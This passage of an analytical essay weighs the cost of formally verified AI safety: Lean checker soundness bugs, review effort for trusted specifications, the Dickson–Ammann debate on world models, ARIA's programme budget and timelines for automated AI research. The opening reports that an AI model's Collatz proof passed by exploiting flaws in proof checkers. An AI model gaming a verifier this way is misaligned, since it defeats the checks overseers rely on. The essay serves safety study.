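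The natural safeguard is a second, independently written checker. For this, comparator can also run nanoda, although the example configuration on Reservoir leaves it off. A week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. According to the Lean team's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. It is reassuring that the proof needed a different flaw in each checker, but an AI system that can find one such flaw may be able to find another.

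More checkers make this harder. On 28 November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, listed 36 of them, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. Fifteen, including the official one, rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test. The fastest checked all of mathlib in about a minute of computing time, against 34 minutes for the official checker, so running several takes little extra computing time. However, some of the 97 proofs re-create known flaws, and rejecting them doesn't show that a checker would catch a new one. The checkers also aren't all independent. For example, lean4lean derives directly from the official program and, according to its Lean Kernel Arena page, probably shares some of its bugs.

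The most ambitious defence is to prove the checker itself correct. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) did this for parts of his version of the checker and found one soundness bug.

These flaws are embarrassing but take fairly little work to fix, because everybody uses the same few checkers and one repair protects every user. Each project, however, has its own specification, which only people who understand the project can review. Comparator's documentation also lists human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks.

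### How long it takes to read a trusted base

A specialist who reads 100 to 200 lines an hour would need 130 to 260 hours, or three to six and a half working weeks, to read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs once. At $100 an hour, this would cost $13,000 to $26,000. The reading speed is an assumption, and dense definitions could easily halve it.

Definitions are slow to read because they depend on one another. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) notes that the definitions and theorems in a Lean project usually form one large connected network. A reviewer has to check what each definition means and whether that matches what the others assume. The tank example failed on the second check. If the 26,000 lines contain 2,600 ten-line definitions and each uses three others, there are 7,800 links to check. At one minute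 per link, that adds 130 hours, so a pass takes 260 to 390 hours.

One review pass probably isn't enough. If AI systems drafted the definitions and got 2% of them wrong (the LeanSide rate for correct steps), 52 of the 2,600 would be faulty. A reviewer who catches nine in ten would leave, on average, about five after one pass, 0.5 after two and 0.05 after three. Three passes take 780 to 1,170 hours, or about 0.4 to 0.6 person-years. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each pass misses errors at random, while reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. It also leaves out the work of rechecking after changes. If someone corrects a basic definition after the second pass, a reviewer must look again at everything that uses it.

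Even so, this is a small fraction of the 20.5 person-years that seL4's verification took, so human reading does not make a trusted base of this size impractical. A base ten times as large would need four to six person-years of the same careful reading, from people who are already scarce.

### The claim that 1 to 5% needs review

*Why Lean?* reports a more encouraging figure, that 95 to 99% of a Lean development needs no human review, which makes reviewing 20 to 100 times more efficient. The figure comes from Lean Compass, Yanahama and Sannai's tool for finding the parts of a project that can change the meaning of a chosen theorem. The tool collects the definitions used in the theorem's statement, then the definitions those use, and so on. It ignores anything that appears only in a proof, because the checker covers that, and it assumes mathlib is correct.

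For one theorem about Brownian motion, this reduced the number of items to read from 227 to 14. The average reduction was 94 to 99% in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, 69% in a library of theoretical physics, 60% for six milestones on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem, and 27% in a cryptographic project made up largely of definitions. A world model would also consist largely of definitions, so the 27% figure is probably the best guide, though it comes from only five theorems. Yanahama and Sannai warn that they counted items, not reading time, and that the remaining items are the definitions, which take longest to read.

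The percentage is also misleading when it is low. The Signal project's 26,000 trusted lines are only 0.4% of its 6.5 million, well below the claimed 1 to 5%, but they still take hundreds of hours to read. If an AI system doubled the length of its proofs, the share needing review would halve, but reviewers would have just as much to read.

The claim works best for famous mathematical problems. In August 2026 OpenAI published 249 pages of new results with Lean proofs, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a reader needs to check only twelve statements. Experts already agree on what these problems mean, and mathlib's reviewers have examined many of the definitions they rely on.

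### Whether AI can audit the specifications

AI systems are useful for finding false statements. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), a project that formalized a logic textbook, AI reviewers try to prove each statement or find a counterexample. If they find a counterexample, the statement goes back for someone to find out what went wrong. This would catch the maximum theorem if it omitted the condition that the set is non-empty. The project also keeps a catalogue of 13 kinds of unfaithful translation, taken from mistakes it had accepted and later reversed, with a telltale sign and a remedy for each.

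Refutation can't catch a statement that is true but useless, but an auditor can look for bad behaviour that the specification permits. If asked for a controller that floods the floor and still satisfies the tank theorem, an AI system should come up with the running pump almost at once. DeepMind's test with two reinstated Signal bugs worked in a similar way. For the tank test, a person has to supply a description of a flood that doesn't depend on the faulty definition.

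A different kind of audit compares the formal text with its source. *MechAlign* (2026) describes a tool that, much like Lean Compass, gathers every project definition that could affect a theorem's meaning. It gives these to an AI reviewer together with the original paper, so the reviewer doesn't have to judge a statement without its definitions. The verdict is still an AI system's opinion, however, and such opinions have a poor record. Meta's AI checks reportedly failed, and the Codex reviewer tested on mathlib proposals held back only 12% of those that maintainers had not accepted unchanged.

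The source can be wrong as well. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses 227 statements from university textbooks to test translation into Lean, and flags 18 as either false as printed or missing necessary context. Textbook errors are usually easy to settle because mathematicians agree on what the theorem should be. Reviewers of a safety specification have no such reference, so they would often have to decide what the requirement should be before they could judge whether the definition matched it.

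## Whether the yardsticks carry over to models of the physical world

The teams behind seL4, CompCert and the Signal proofs could compare their formal descriptions with written documents, such as a processor manual or a language standard. Flyspeck's team had a written proof. No such text exists for a world model of a power grid or a hospital. Modelers can take the physics from textbooks, but they have to measure a particular grid to learn whether their equations fit it. A proof can't replace the measurements, because it takes the equations as given.

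### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the most detailed case against expecting proofs about the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool, PropCheck, to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have ended the mission. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

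Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework paper and now directs the British programme, replied to Dickson and other critics in January 2025. She agrees with Dickson that every model of a physical system is an approximation, but argues that a guarantee needs a sound model, not an exact one. A model is sound if whatever happens is among the possibilities it allows.

In the earlier water tank example, a sensor that read 3 litres low led the controller to overflow the tank, although the proof was correct. Suppose the model now assumes only that the true level is within 3 litres of the reading r. The controller has to plan for the highest possible level, r + 3, so its upper limit on the flow becomes (m − r − 3)/ε. At a reading of 95 litres, this is 0.2 litres per second instead of 0.5. If the tank really holds 98 litres, it reaches exactly 100 after 10 seconds and does not overflow.

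This also answers much of Dickson's objection about measurement, which is that physical models need detailed data about the starting state and such data are often unobtainable. His example is a Google project that mapped one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that only a model that makes exact predictions needs complete data. The tank example supports her point, since the controller never receives the true level.

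But somebody still has to know that the sensor is never more than 3 litres out. Soundness is a claim about the world, and if it is false, it undermines the guarantee as much as a wrong equation would. In Ammann's own example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann notes that the approximation has no certified error bound. She suggests adding a monitor like the one for the water tank.

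Allowing for more error also makes the system less useful, as the passer-by's tap did in the tank example. A model of an economy loose enough to be certainly sound might rule out nearly every action. Ammann's reply therefore answers Dickson's objection only in domains where engineers can put tight limits on their errors.

Biology is a hard case. Dickson considers a DNA synthesizer that must refuse any harmful sequence. He argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effect on a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell with 2 billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

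Ammann thinks a much smaller calculation would be enough to show that a virus can't infect people. It would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the outer membrane of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. The calculation for each pair would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If, for illustration, a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds on their surface, there are 90,000 pairs to check.

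Ammann's method makes the problem smaller but doesn't cover all of it. Dickson pointed out that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, and a test for entry into cells would miss that. Ammann concedes that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, so deciding on exceptions would take more biology. She accepts that the full scheme is too hard at present. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, which is a figure of speech. Nobody in this exchange describes a working version of even one of the 90,000 checks.

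A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he attacks a stronger claim than the framework paper makes, since one of the paper's examples is a machine that refuses only certain pathogens. The objection is fair for that example, but Dickson is criticising another of the paper's examples, a synthesizer that would judge the risk of any given sequence.

The two sides disagree less about modelling people. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot will never spread misinformation. Someone might repeat its answer in a speech or an email, so its developers can't know whose mind to model, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Ammann accepts that guaranteed-safe methods don't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, rather than on averages over many people. Dalrymple and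 colleagues likewise doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, since it would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

Critics object that advocates of the approach cite powerful general AI to show that it matters, but closed domains such as power grids to show that it is feasible. Ammann answers that protecting grids, water systems and software would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do. That is a reason to fund the work, but the guarantee would then cover systems such as a grid's controller and wouldn't constrain a general AI system that somebody else is running.

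Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to transform modelling until it surpassed human experts. He reasoned that experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, so expert-level AI would only add the same kind of labour. One million hours is 500 person-years, or 22 times the effort that went into seL4. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models, search the scientific literature and find counterexamples, much as they already helped programmers.

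The Fermat and Signal projects confirm what both of them expected about proofs. AI agents also wrote the Signal project's description of the processor, but they could work from a manual, so this is weak evidence that they could model a hospital. Dickson's argument is strongest where progress depends on experiments, because more experts can't make a cell culture grow faster. It is weaker for a power grid, where the laws are known and much of the work is writing them down.

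His remaining objection is that a proof may not match the actual machine. A proof about a synthesizer is no use if the factory wired a particular unit differently, and people using a chatbot over the internet can't see what system is answering them. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, which could tie a proof to particular software and chips. These can't show that a plant's valves and cables match the model, so the physical inspections Dickson describes would still be necessary. Ammann's 2026 plan lists as an open problem how a regulator can know that a proof applies to the system in question.

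### How much measuring a model needs

The tank also gives a rough idea of the cost of validation, which means checking a model against reality. Earlier, an error rate of one in a million per step gave a lower bound on safety of 99.1% over a day and about 4% over a year. Suppose that engineers record, at each 10-second step, whether the real level falls within the range the model allows. If the model is wrong with probability δ at each step, the chance of seeing no error in N steps is

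(1 − δ)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/δ.

To be 95% confident that δ is below one in a million, the engineers need about 3 million steps without an error, or nearly a year of watching one tank. That result supports only the 4% bound for the following year. Raising the bound to 99% requires a δ of about 3 in a billion, which would take about 950 million steps without an error, or 300 years of one tank's operation.

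They could watch 300 identical tanks for a year instead. Assigning more AI agents to the proof wouldn't shorten the wait, so a yardstick based on lines of proof doesn't fit this work. Ammann suggests verifying an AI system for a short period and then checking it again. This makes each proof easier but doesn't reduce the risk over a year unless the daily checks also find and correct errors in the model. Without such corrections, 365 daily guarantees of 99.1% multiply to about 4%.

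The calculation overstates how much validation real engineering needs because it treats the engineers as if they knew no physics. Nobody doubts that water is conserved, so the uncertainty lies in leaks, sensors and pumps, which engineers can test separately. Many modelling errors also wouldn't make the tank overflow. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers did this with approximate models, which yield what Dickson would call estimates rather than guarantees. In a domain with few reliable laws, the validation needed would be closer to the calculated figure.

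The specification can make validation harder still. As an example, Dalrymple's 2024 plan for the programme requires that

P(someone suffers harm under the AI controller and would not have suffered it if the controller had done nothing) < 1/10,000,

where chance events are the same in both cases. If a storm would have cut off a hospital's power anyway, the power cut doesn't count against the controller. To apply this rule, the developers need a model of the grid with the controller and another of the grid without it. They can never observe both on the same day, so they can only test the comparison indirectly, for instance by matching similar days. They also need a definition of harm.

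### Levels of world model and specification

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the required rigour to vary. They rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table applies their levels to the tank, and the last column is a judgement about where most of the effort would go.

| Level | World model | Version for the tank | Main effort |
|---|---|---|---|
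| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | A controller trained on old records | Collecting data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts the next level | Training and testing |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models people wrote | A program that proposes many equations and gives enough weight to x′ = f | Training, and comparison with known science |
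| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | x′ = f, with terms for leaks and sensor error | Expert review and measurement |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof from fluid mechanics that x′ = f holds within a stated error | Very large proofs |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | "The controller never orders more than (m − x)/ε" | An ordinary software proof |

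Effort doesn't rise steadily with the level. Level 5 can be among the levels that take the least work, because the theorem concerns only the controller and holds whatever the tank does, but for the same reason it can't rule out an overflow. Proofs about software alone are close to this level, so the seL4 and CompCert figures apply best here. Level 4 probably takes the most work. Dalrymple and colleagues name its "immense computational complexity" as a main challenge and propose to build it in layers, as scientists do when they describe a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

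A single system can use rigorous models for engineered parts such as sensors and weaker ones for social behaviour, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out a complicated plan to harm people, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But this doesn't show that people could audit such models. The AI system needs to predict only how its own plan will unfold, while the people guarding against it need a model that covers every plan it might try.

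Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. At level 3, people write rules for limited properties, such as the tank's upper limit. At level 4, the rules are logical, but neural networks supply some of the concepts, such as what counts as a pedestrian. At level 5, AI systems write the parts and people audit all of them, roughly as in the Signal project. At level 6, hand-written rules cover safety comprehensively. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in any situation.

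Moving from level 3 to level 6 takes a lot of work because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once someone optimises for it. A strong AI system will find the gaps between a simple rule and what its authors meant. A few rules are enough only if the system has few ways to do harm outside them, as in a narrow domain. Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car, for example, would have a full rulebook for specified driving scenarios and a smaller set of core rules for all others. Its specification can forbid collisions without defining what a correctly recognised pedestrian is.

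The effort needed to model a domain probably depends more on whether people built it than on how narrow the task is. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a data-centre manager, whose world model covers shared computers, tenants and secure hardware, and a medical adviser, whose model covers the human body. Each system does one job, but people designed the data centre and documented much of it, while the body has no design documents. A power grid falls in between, because it has design documents for its equipment but not for its weather or customers.

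The verifier also has levels, from 0 to 10. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need at least level 8. At level 9 the verifier gives a true upper bound on the probability of failure, while at level 7 its estimate is guaranteed to be correct only if the tests run forever. A revision of Dalrymple's 2024 plan nevertheless opened the programme to levels 7 to 9, provided the weaker methods included adversarial training.

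### ARIA's programme as a budget

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is funding Safeguarded AI with £59 million, and the programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027 under Ammann's plan. At £150,000 per person-year, that would pay for at most about 390 person-years, or 17 times the effort that went into seL4. The real number must be lower, since the programme also has to pay for computing and administration.

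Even with that budget, Dalrymple's 2024 plan was to build tools and a proof of concept in "at least one narrow domain", where full use would be worth billions of pounds, rather than a general world model. His candidate domains were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials and running mobile networks.

The original programme had three parts. The first would build the modelling language, software and interfaces. ARIA's call for the theory work in this part offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, spread over 10 to 16 awards. The second part, on machine learning, would give £18 million to one non-profit team, which ARIA (2025) expected to work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. The third would apply the tools. According to Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, teams would first establish what customers needed, which could include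 finding datasets and designing tests for the models. Two to four groups would then receive significant funding to build applications.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in 2025 because general AI systems were improving so fast. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have selected no team anyway. ARIA then dropped the second phase of the applications work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, but let the first-phase projects finish. It said the same progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple also cited the faster feedback in information technology.

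These reasons don't include physical models having proved too hard, though one of them, faster feedback, is related to that problem. In ARIA's current cybersecurity call, teams work in eight-week sprints and a separate group attacks each verified system. Researchers can't test a model of the power grid by repeatedly causing blackouts. Ammann's plan still includes energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme may now end without the physical demonstration that would have given the best evidence of cost. For scientific subjects such as climate and epidemics, the plan suggests that verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness, which concedes much of Dickson's case.

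In one first-phase project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. If each interview took two working days, including preparation and notes, they alone would have taken about 0.7 person-years. The interviews would also be hard to hand over to a proof-writing system, because much of what the team needed to know was in people's heads.

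Dalrymple's 2024 plan also gives a timetable for the larger goal. It includes a simplified game-theory model in which rival countries and companies decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees until the danger from rogue AI has passed. In the model, people currently believe this would take 30 years of research. After a successful programme they would believe it takes 13, and the true figure would be 10. Dalrymple wanted a figure under 15 years because a longer wait removes the players' reason to cooperate in the model.

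Ten years after the programme's planned end would be 2037. But the figures 30, 13 and 10 come from a diagram about incentives, so they are much weaker evidence than a count of the work to be done. Ammann's 2026 plan no longer relies on the agreement those figures were meant to encourage. It says timely international consensus has become less likely, and it gives no date for a general world model.

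## An estimate worked through for a world model and its safety specification

seL4's figures allow a rough estimate for a world model of limited scope, such as a model of a regional power grid. The estimate has four inputs, and anyone who disagrees with a value can change it and redo the arithmetic:

- s is the size of the world model and safety specification together, relative to seL4's specification.
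- a is the number of person-years needed to specify something of seL4's size.
- b is the number of person-years needed to prove it correct without AI.
- k is the factor by which AI makes proof cheaper.

If the proof grows in proportion to the specification,

effort = a·s + b·s/k.

If it grows with the square of the specification, as the seL4 group's measurements suggest,

effort = a·s + b·s²/k.

AI systems use computing rather than working time, so the proof term counts every $200,000 of their computing as one person-year. At that rate, $10 million of computing counts as 50 person-years.

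### Values taken from seL4

The seL4 team spent 2 person-years on its prototype, including design and documentation, and 0.5 on its two formal specifications. That gives a = 2.5. Tools and libraries took 9 person-years and the two refinement proofs took 11, so b = 20.

The value of a is probably too low for a world model. The seL4 team corrected many design errors in its specifications during the proofs and counted that work as proof effort. If an AI system wrote the proofs, people would still have to decide how to correct such errors, so a = 5 would be just as defensible.

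The size s, a multiple of the 4,900 lines in seL4's abstract specification, is harder to choose. The 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs correspond to an s of about 5. An s of 50 means about 245,000 lines, or a fifth of mathlib without blank lines and comments. Nobody knows how many lines a usable model of a power grid would need, and 50 is only a guess for a project much larger than the Signal one but still confined to one domain.

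For s = 50 and quadratic growth, specifying takes 2.5 × 50 = 125 person-years. Proving takes 20 × 50² = 50,000 person-years without AI, or 50 if AI makes proof 1,000 times cheaper. The totals in person-years are:

| Size s | Growth of proof | No AI (k = 1) | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Linear | 112.5 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| 5 | Quadratic | 512.5 | 17.5 | 13 |
| 50 | Linear | 1,125 | 135 | 126 |
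| 50 | Quadratic | 50,125 | 625 | 175 |

The estimate of 50,125 person-years is not a forecast, because it would occupy 1,000 people for about 50 years and any sensible team would divide the model first. Ten separate parts of size 5 would need 10 × 20 × 5² = 5,000 person-years of proof instead of 50,000.

The parts also need descriptions of how they fit together. If these add 10% to the specification, dividing the model lowers the total for k = 1,000 from 175 to about 144 person-years. For k = 10,000 it raises the total from 130 to about 138, because the extra specification work takes more time than the division saves on proof. Teams might still divide the model, since reviewers can read small parts more easily.

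The formula also scales up the 9 person-years spent on tools, which a team needs to build only once. Holding those 9 person-years fixed cuts the largest figure from 50,125 to about 27,600, but it lowers the 175 only to between 153 and 162.

### How much more a cheaper proof would save

Specifying costs more than proving once k exceeds b/a under linear growth, or b·s/a under quadratic growth. With these values, the threshold is 8 under linear growth. Under quadratic growth, it is 40 for s = 5 and 400 for s = 50.

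Beyond the threshold, automating proof further saves little work. For s = 50 and quadratic growth, raising k from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the total from 175 to 130 person-years. Even if proofs took no work, the total would still be 125.

But k = 1,000 is higher than any saving reported so far. Reported savings range from 4 to 300 times for the software projects with some human baseline, and the Fermat proof was perhaps 20 to 250 times cheaper than a human version. At k = 100, proof still takes 500 of the 625 person-years in the largest case. Specification is therefore already the main work for something the size of the Signal project, but reducing proof effort further would still save a lot of work on a model ten times as large, unless the model divides cleanly into parts.

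A market price would be the best evidence for k, because a buyer could compare it with a quote from human specialists. The Signal work has no market price. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind did the project for free and has not said whether it plans to sell such a service.

### What help with specifications would save

AI help with writing the specification would lower a. The table shows the total person-years for s = 50 and quadratic growth.

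| a | Specifying | Total for k = 100 | Total for k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 5 | 250 | 750 | 300 |
| 2.5 | 125 | 625 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 525 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 505 | 55 |

The Signal project suggests that *a* can be much lower. Its specifications took perhaps 0.35 to 0.7 person-years and *s* was about 5.3, so *a* was roughly 0.07 to 0.13, about 20 to 35 times below seL4's figure. A team modelling a grid would have much less written material to start from, though.

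Three careful readings of the Signal project's trusted lines take about 0.1 person-years for each seL4-sized piece, which sets a lower limit on *a*. Pushing *a* lower would mean reading the specification less carefully or not at all.

Help with specifications may also save more time than money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on its own staff's use of AI agents, puts the median researcher's usage in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, three times the $200,000 assumed here for the person. A team that used agents this heavily and cut a from 2.5 to 0.5 would need 25 person-years instead of 125, but its spending would fall only from $25 million to $20 million. List prices may be well above what the computing costs OpenAI. Still, the main benefit is needing a fifth as many specialist-years, because specialists are the scarcer resource.

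### Adding the cost of measurement

The terms so far leave out the work of checking the model against the world. A simple way to include it is to add n·v to the total, where n is the number of assumptions somebody has to check by measurement and v is the person-years each one takes.

Even seL4's proof depends on assumptions of this kind. Klein and colleagues list several things their processor model leaves out, including the TLB, a small store of recently used address translations. Engineers need tests to check such assumptions, but Klein and colleagues point out that tests depend on assumptions too. Wrong data in the kernel's address tables could cause TLB errors even if a test had exercised every path through the code. Likewise, a transformer that behaves as modelled on a mild day may not do so in a heatwave.

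If a grid model rests on 200 assumptions about equipment, weather and customers, and each takes one person three months to test, testing adds 200 × 0.25 = 50 person-years. That raises the total from 175 to 225 person-years for k = 1,000, or from 625 to 675 for k = 100. ARIA's whole budget could buy at most 390 person-years, which would cover the first total but not the second. If each assumption instead took between two and a half weeks and a year to test, testing would add 10 to 200 person-years.

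Better proof tools don't reduce the measurement work, which also has to be repeated as equipment ages and customers change their habits. If a tenth of the assumptions need retesting each year, upkeep takes 5 person-years annually, and ten years of it takes as much work as the original measurements.

Klein and colleagues warn that novel projects are especially likely to have their costs underestimated. Nobody has built a verified world model of this size, so the true cost is more likely to be above these figures than below them.

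### From person-years to calendar time

Proof work can be split among many machines, as it was in the Fermat and Signal projects, and spending more on computing would probably make a larger proof faster too. People can also split the work of writing the model if its parts are separate. Engineers can test many electrical transformers at once, but electricity demand changes with the seasons, so a model of it needs about a year of records. People have to agree on what counts as acceptable harm before most of the specification can be written, and outside reviewers can't finish until the model stops changing.

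The table gives a fast and a slow case for s = 50. The fast case assumes a = 0.5 and 40 specialists, and the slow case assumes a = 2.5 and 25 specialists. The other durations are guesses.

| Step | What limits the pace | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the requirement | Consultation and negotiation | 6 months | 2 years |
| Writing the model and specification | Number of specialists | 8 months | 5 years |
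| Finishing the proof | Computing, and errors found late | 1 month | 6 months |
| Measuring | Seasons and rare events | 1 year | 3 years |
| Outside review | Regulators and independent experts | 6 months | 2 years |
| Total, one step after another | | 33 months | 12.5 years |
| Total, measuring while writing | | 24 months | 9.5 years |

Measuring can only partly overlap with writing, because nobody knows exactly what to measure until the assumptions are written. The true totals therefore lie between the last two rows. Two years for review does not seem pessimistic, given that CompCert received its first credit towards aviation certification eighteen years after its first public release.

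If AI systems could write the model and the proof in a day, the overlapping schedule in the fast case would still take 24 months, because the year of measurement already sets its length. The slow case would shrink from 9.5 years to 7. AI could shorten the remaining steps somewhat, for instance by preparing material for reviewers, but measurement would still have to wait for winter.

METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, found a similar contrast inside Anthropic. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a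 whole would go about 1.8 times as fast, since 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8. This may not explain the gap, because the staff estimates are informal and concern a recent model, and METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress.

### The case for AI researchers in 2027

Whether 24 months or 12 years is too long depends on when AI systems can do AI research without people, since their abilities could then grow much faster than now. Forecasters have recently moved that date earlier, mainly because METR estimated a 1.9-times speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

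Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, build on that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

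Their methods give dates more than a year apart. Their detailed model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, while an extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already put the chance of an AI system training its own successor without human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026).

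These forecasts change quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for an automated coder, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and another's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Less than three months before the November update, the group's most aggressive model assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report.

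### The case for a later date

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes, according to Google's internal data, or 16 minutes, according to OpenAI's. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. He also finds that the gap is widening, because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete at that success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

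His figures can be used to estimate roughly when agents would reliably complete month-long tasks. A month of work is about 10,000 minutes, or 625 times 16 minutes, so reaching it takes a little over nine doublings. That would happen around the end of 2029 at one doubling every four months, or around the start of 2036 at one doubling a year. Research also involves more than long tasks, so people might still be needed even then.

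The evidence from METR is hard for outsiders to weigh. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and reports that a METR researcher also wants far more concrete evidence made public. Naam cites two economists whose analysis suggests that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

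Physical and practical limits could also slow progress. The British AI Security Institute warned the prime minister on 30 November that AI could considerably speed up its own development in 2027. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the institute admitted that this was conjecture and said that shortages of computing power and training data, and AI systems' trouble with ambiguous results, could slow progress.

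### Which date matters for a world model

The fast and slow views differ partly because they are based on different success rates. OpenAI estimates that in March its agents completed 23% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 13% of those that take four to eight. By October the figures were 46% and 35%. If the increase was steady, agents reached 23% on the longer tasks in about June, three months after they were at 23% on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at that success rate therefore doubled in roughly three months, which is as fast as the benchmark trends. Naam's slower growth is for an 80% success rate.

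A success rate of one in four is good enough for writing proofs, because the proof checker easily rejects the failures, but poor for writing specifications, because a person has to find the wrong ones. The fast view is therefore a better guide to k, and the slow view is a better guide to a. OpenAI's success rates are just as uneven across kinds of work. Agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models.

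A project that started in January 2027 would finish between the end of 2028 and autumn 2029 in the fast case, and between mid-2036 and mid-2039 in the slow case. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive at least a year before the fast project ended. That researcher might write the rest of the model almost at once, but the team would still have to wait for measurements and review. If agents' abilities grow at the slowest rate above, agents would not reliably do a month's work until more than six years after the fast project finished, though they would do so before the slow project finished.

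Forecasts between the two views leave little time to spare. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to the METR report, the commentator thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless developers slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The fast project could finish at about that time if everything overlapped, and it would produce a verified model of one power grid.

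Developers or governments could also deliberately slow frontier development. Lifland and colleagues urge this, and thezvi notes that it would lengthen these timelines. A slowdown would help a world-model project more than faster proofs would, because measurement, consultation and review could continue during it. A one-year pause would cover half of the 24 months, and existing AI systems could write specifications and proofs during that year.
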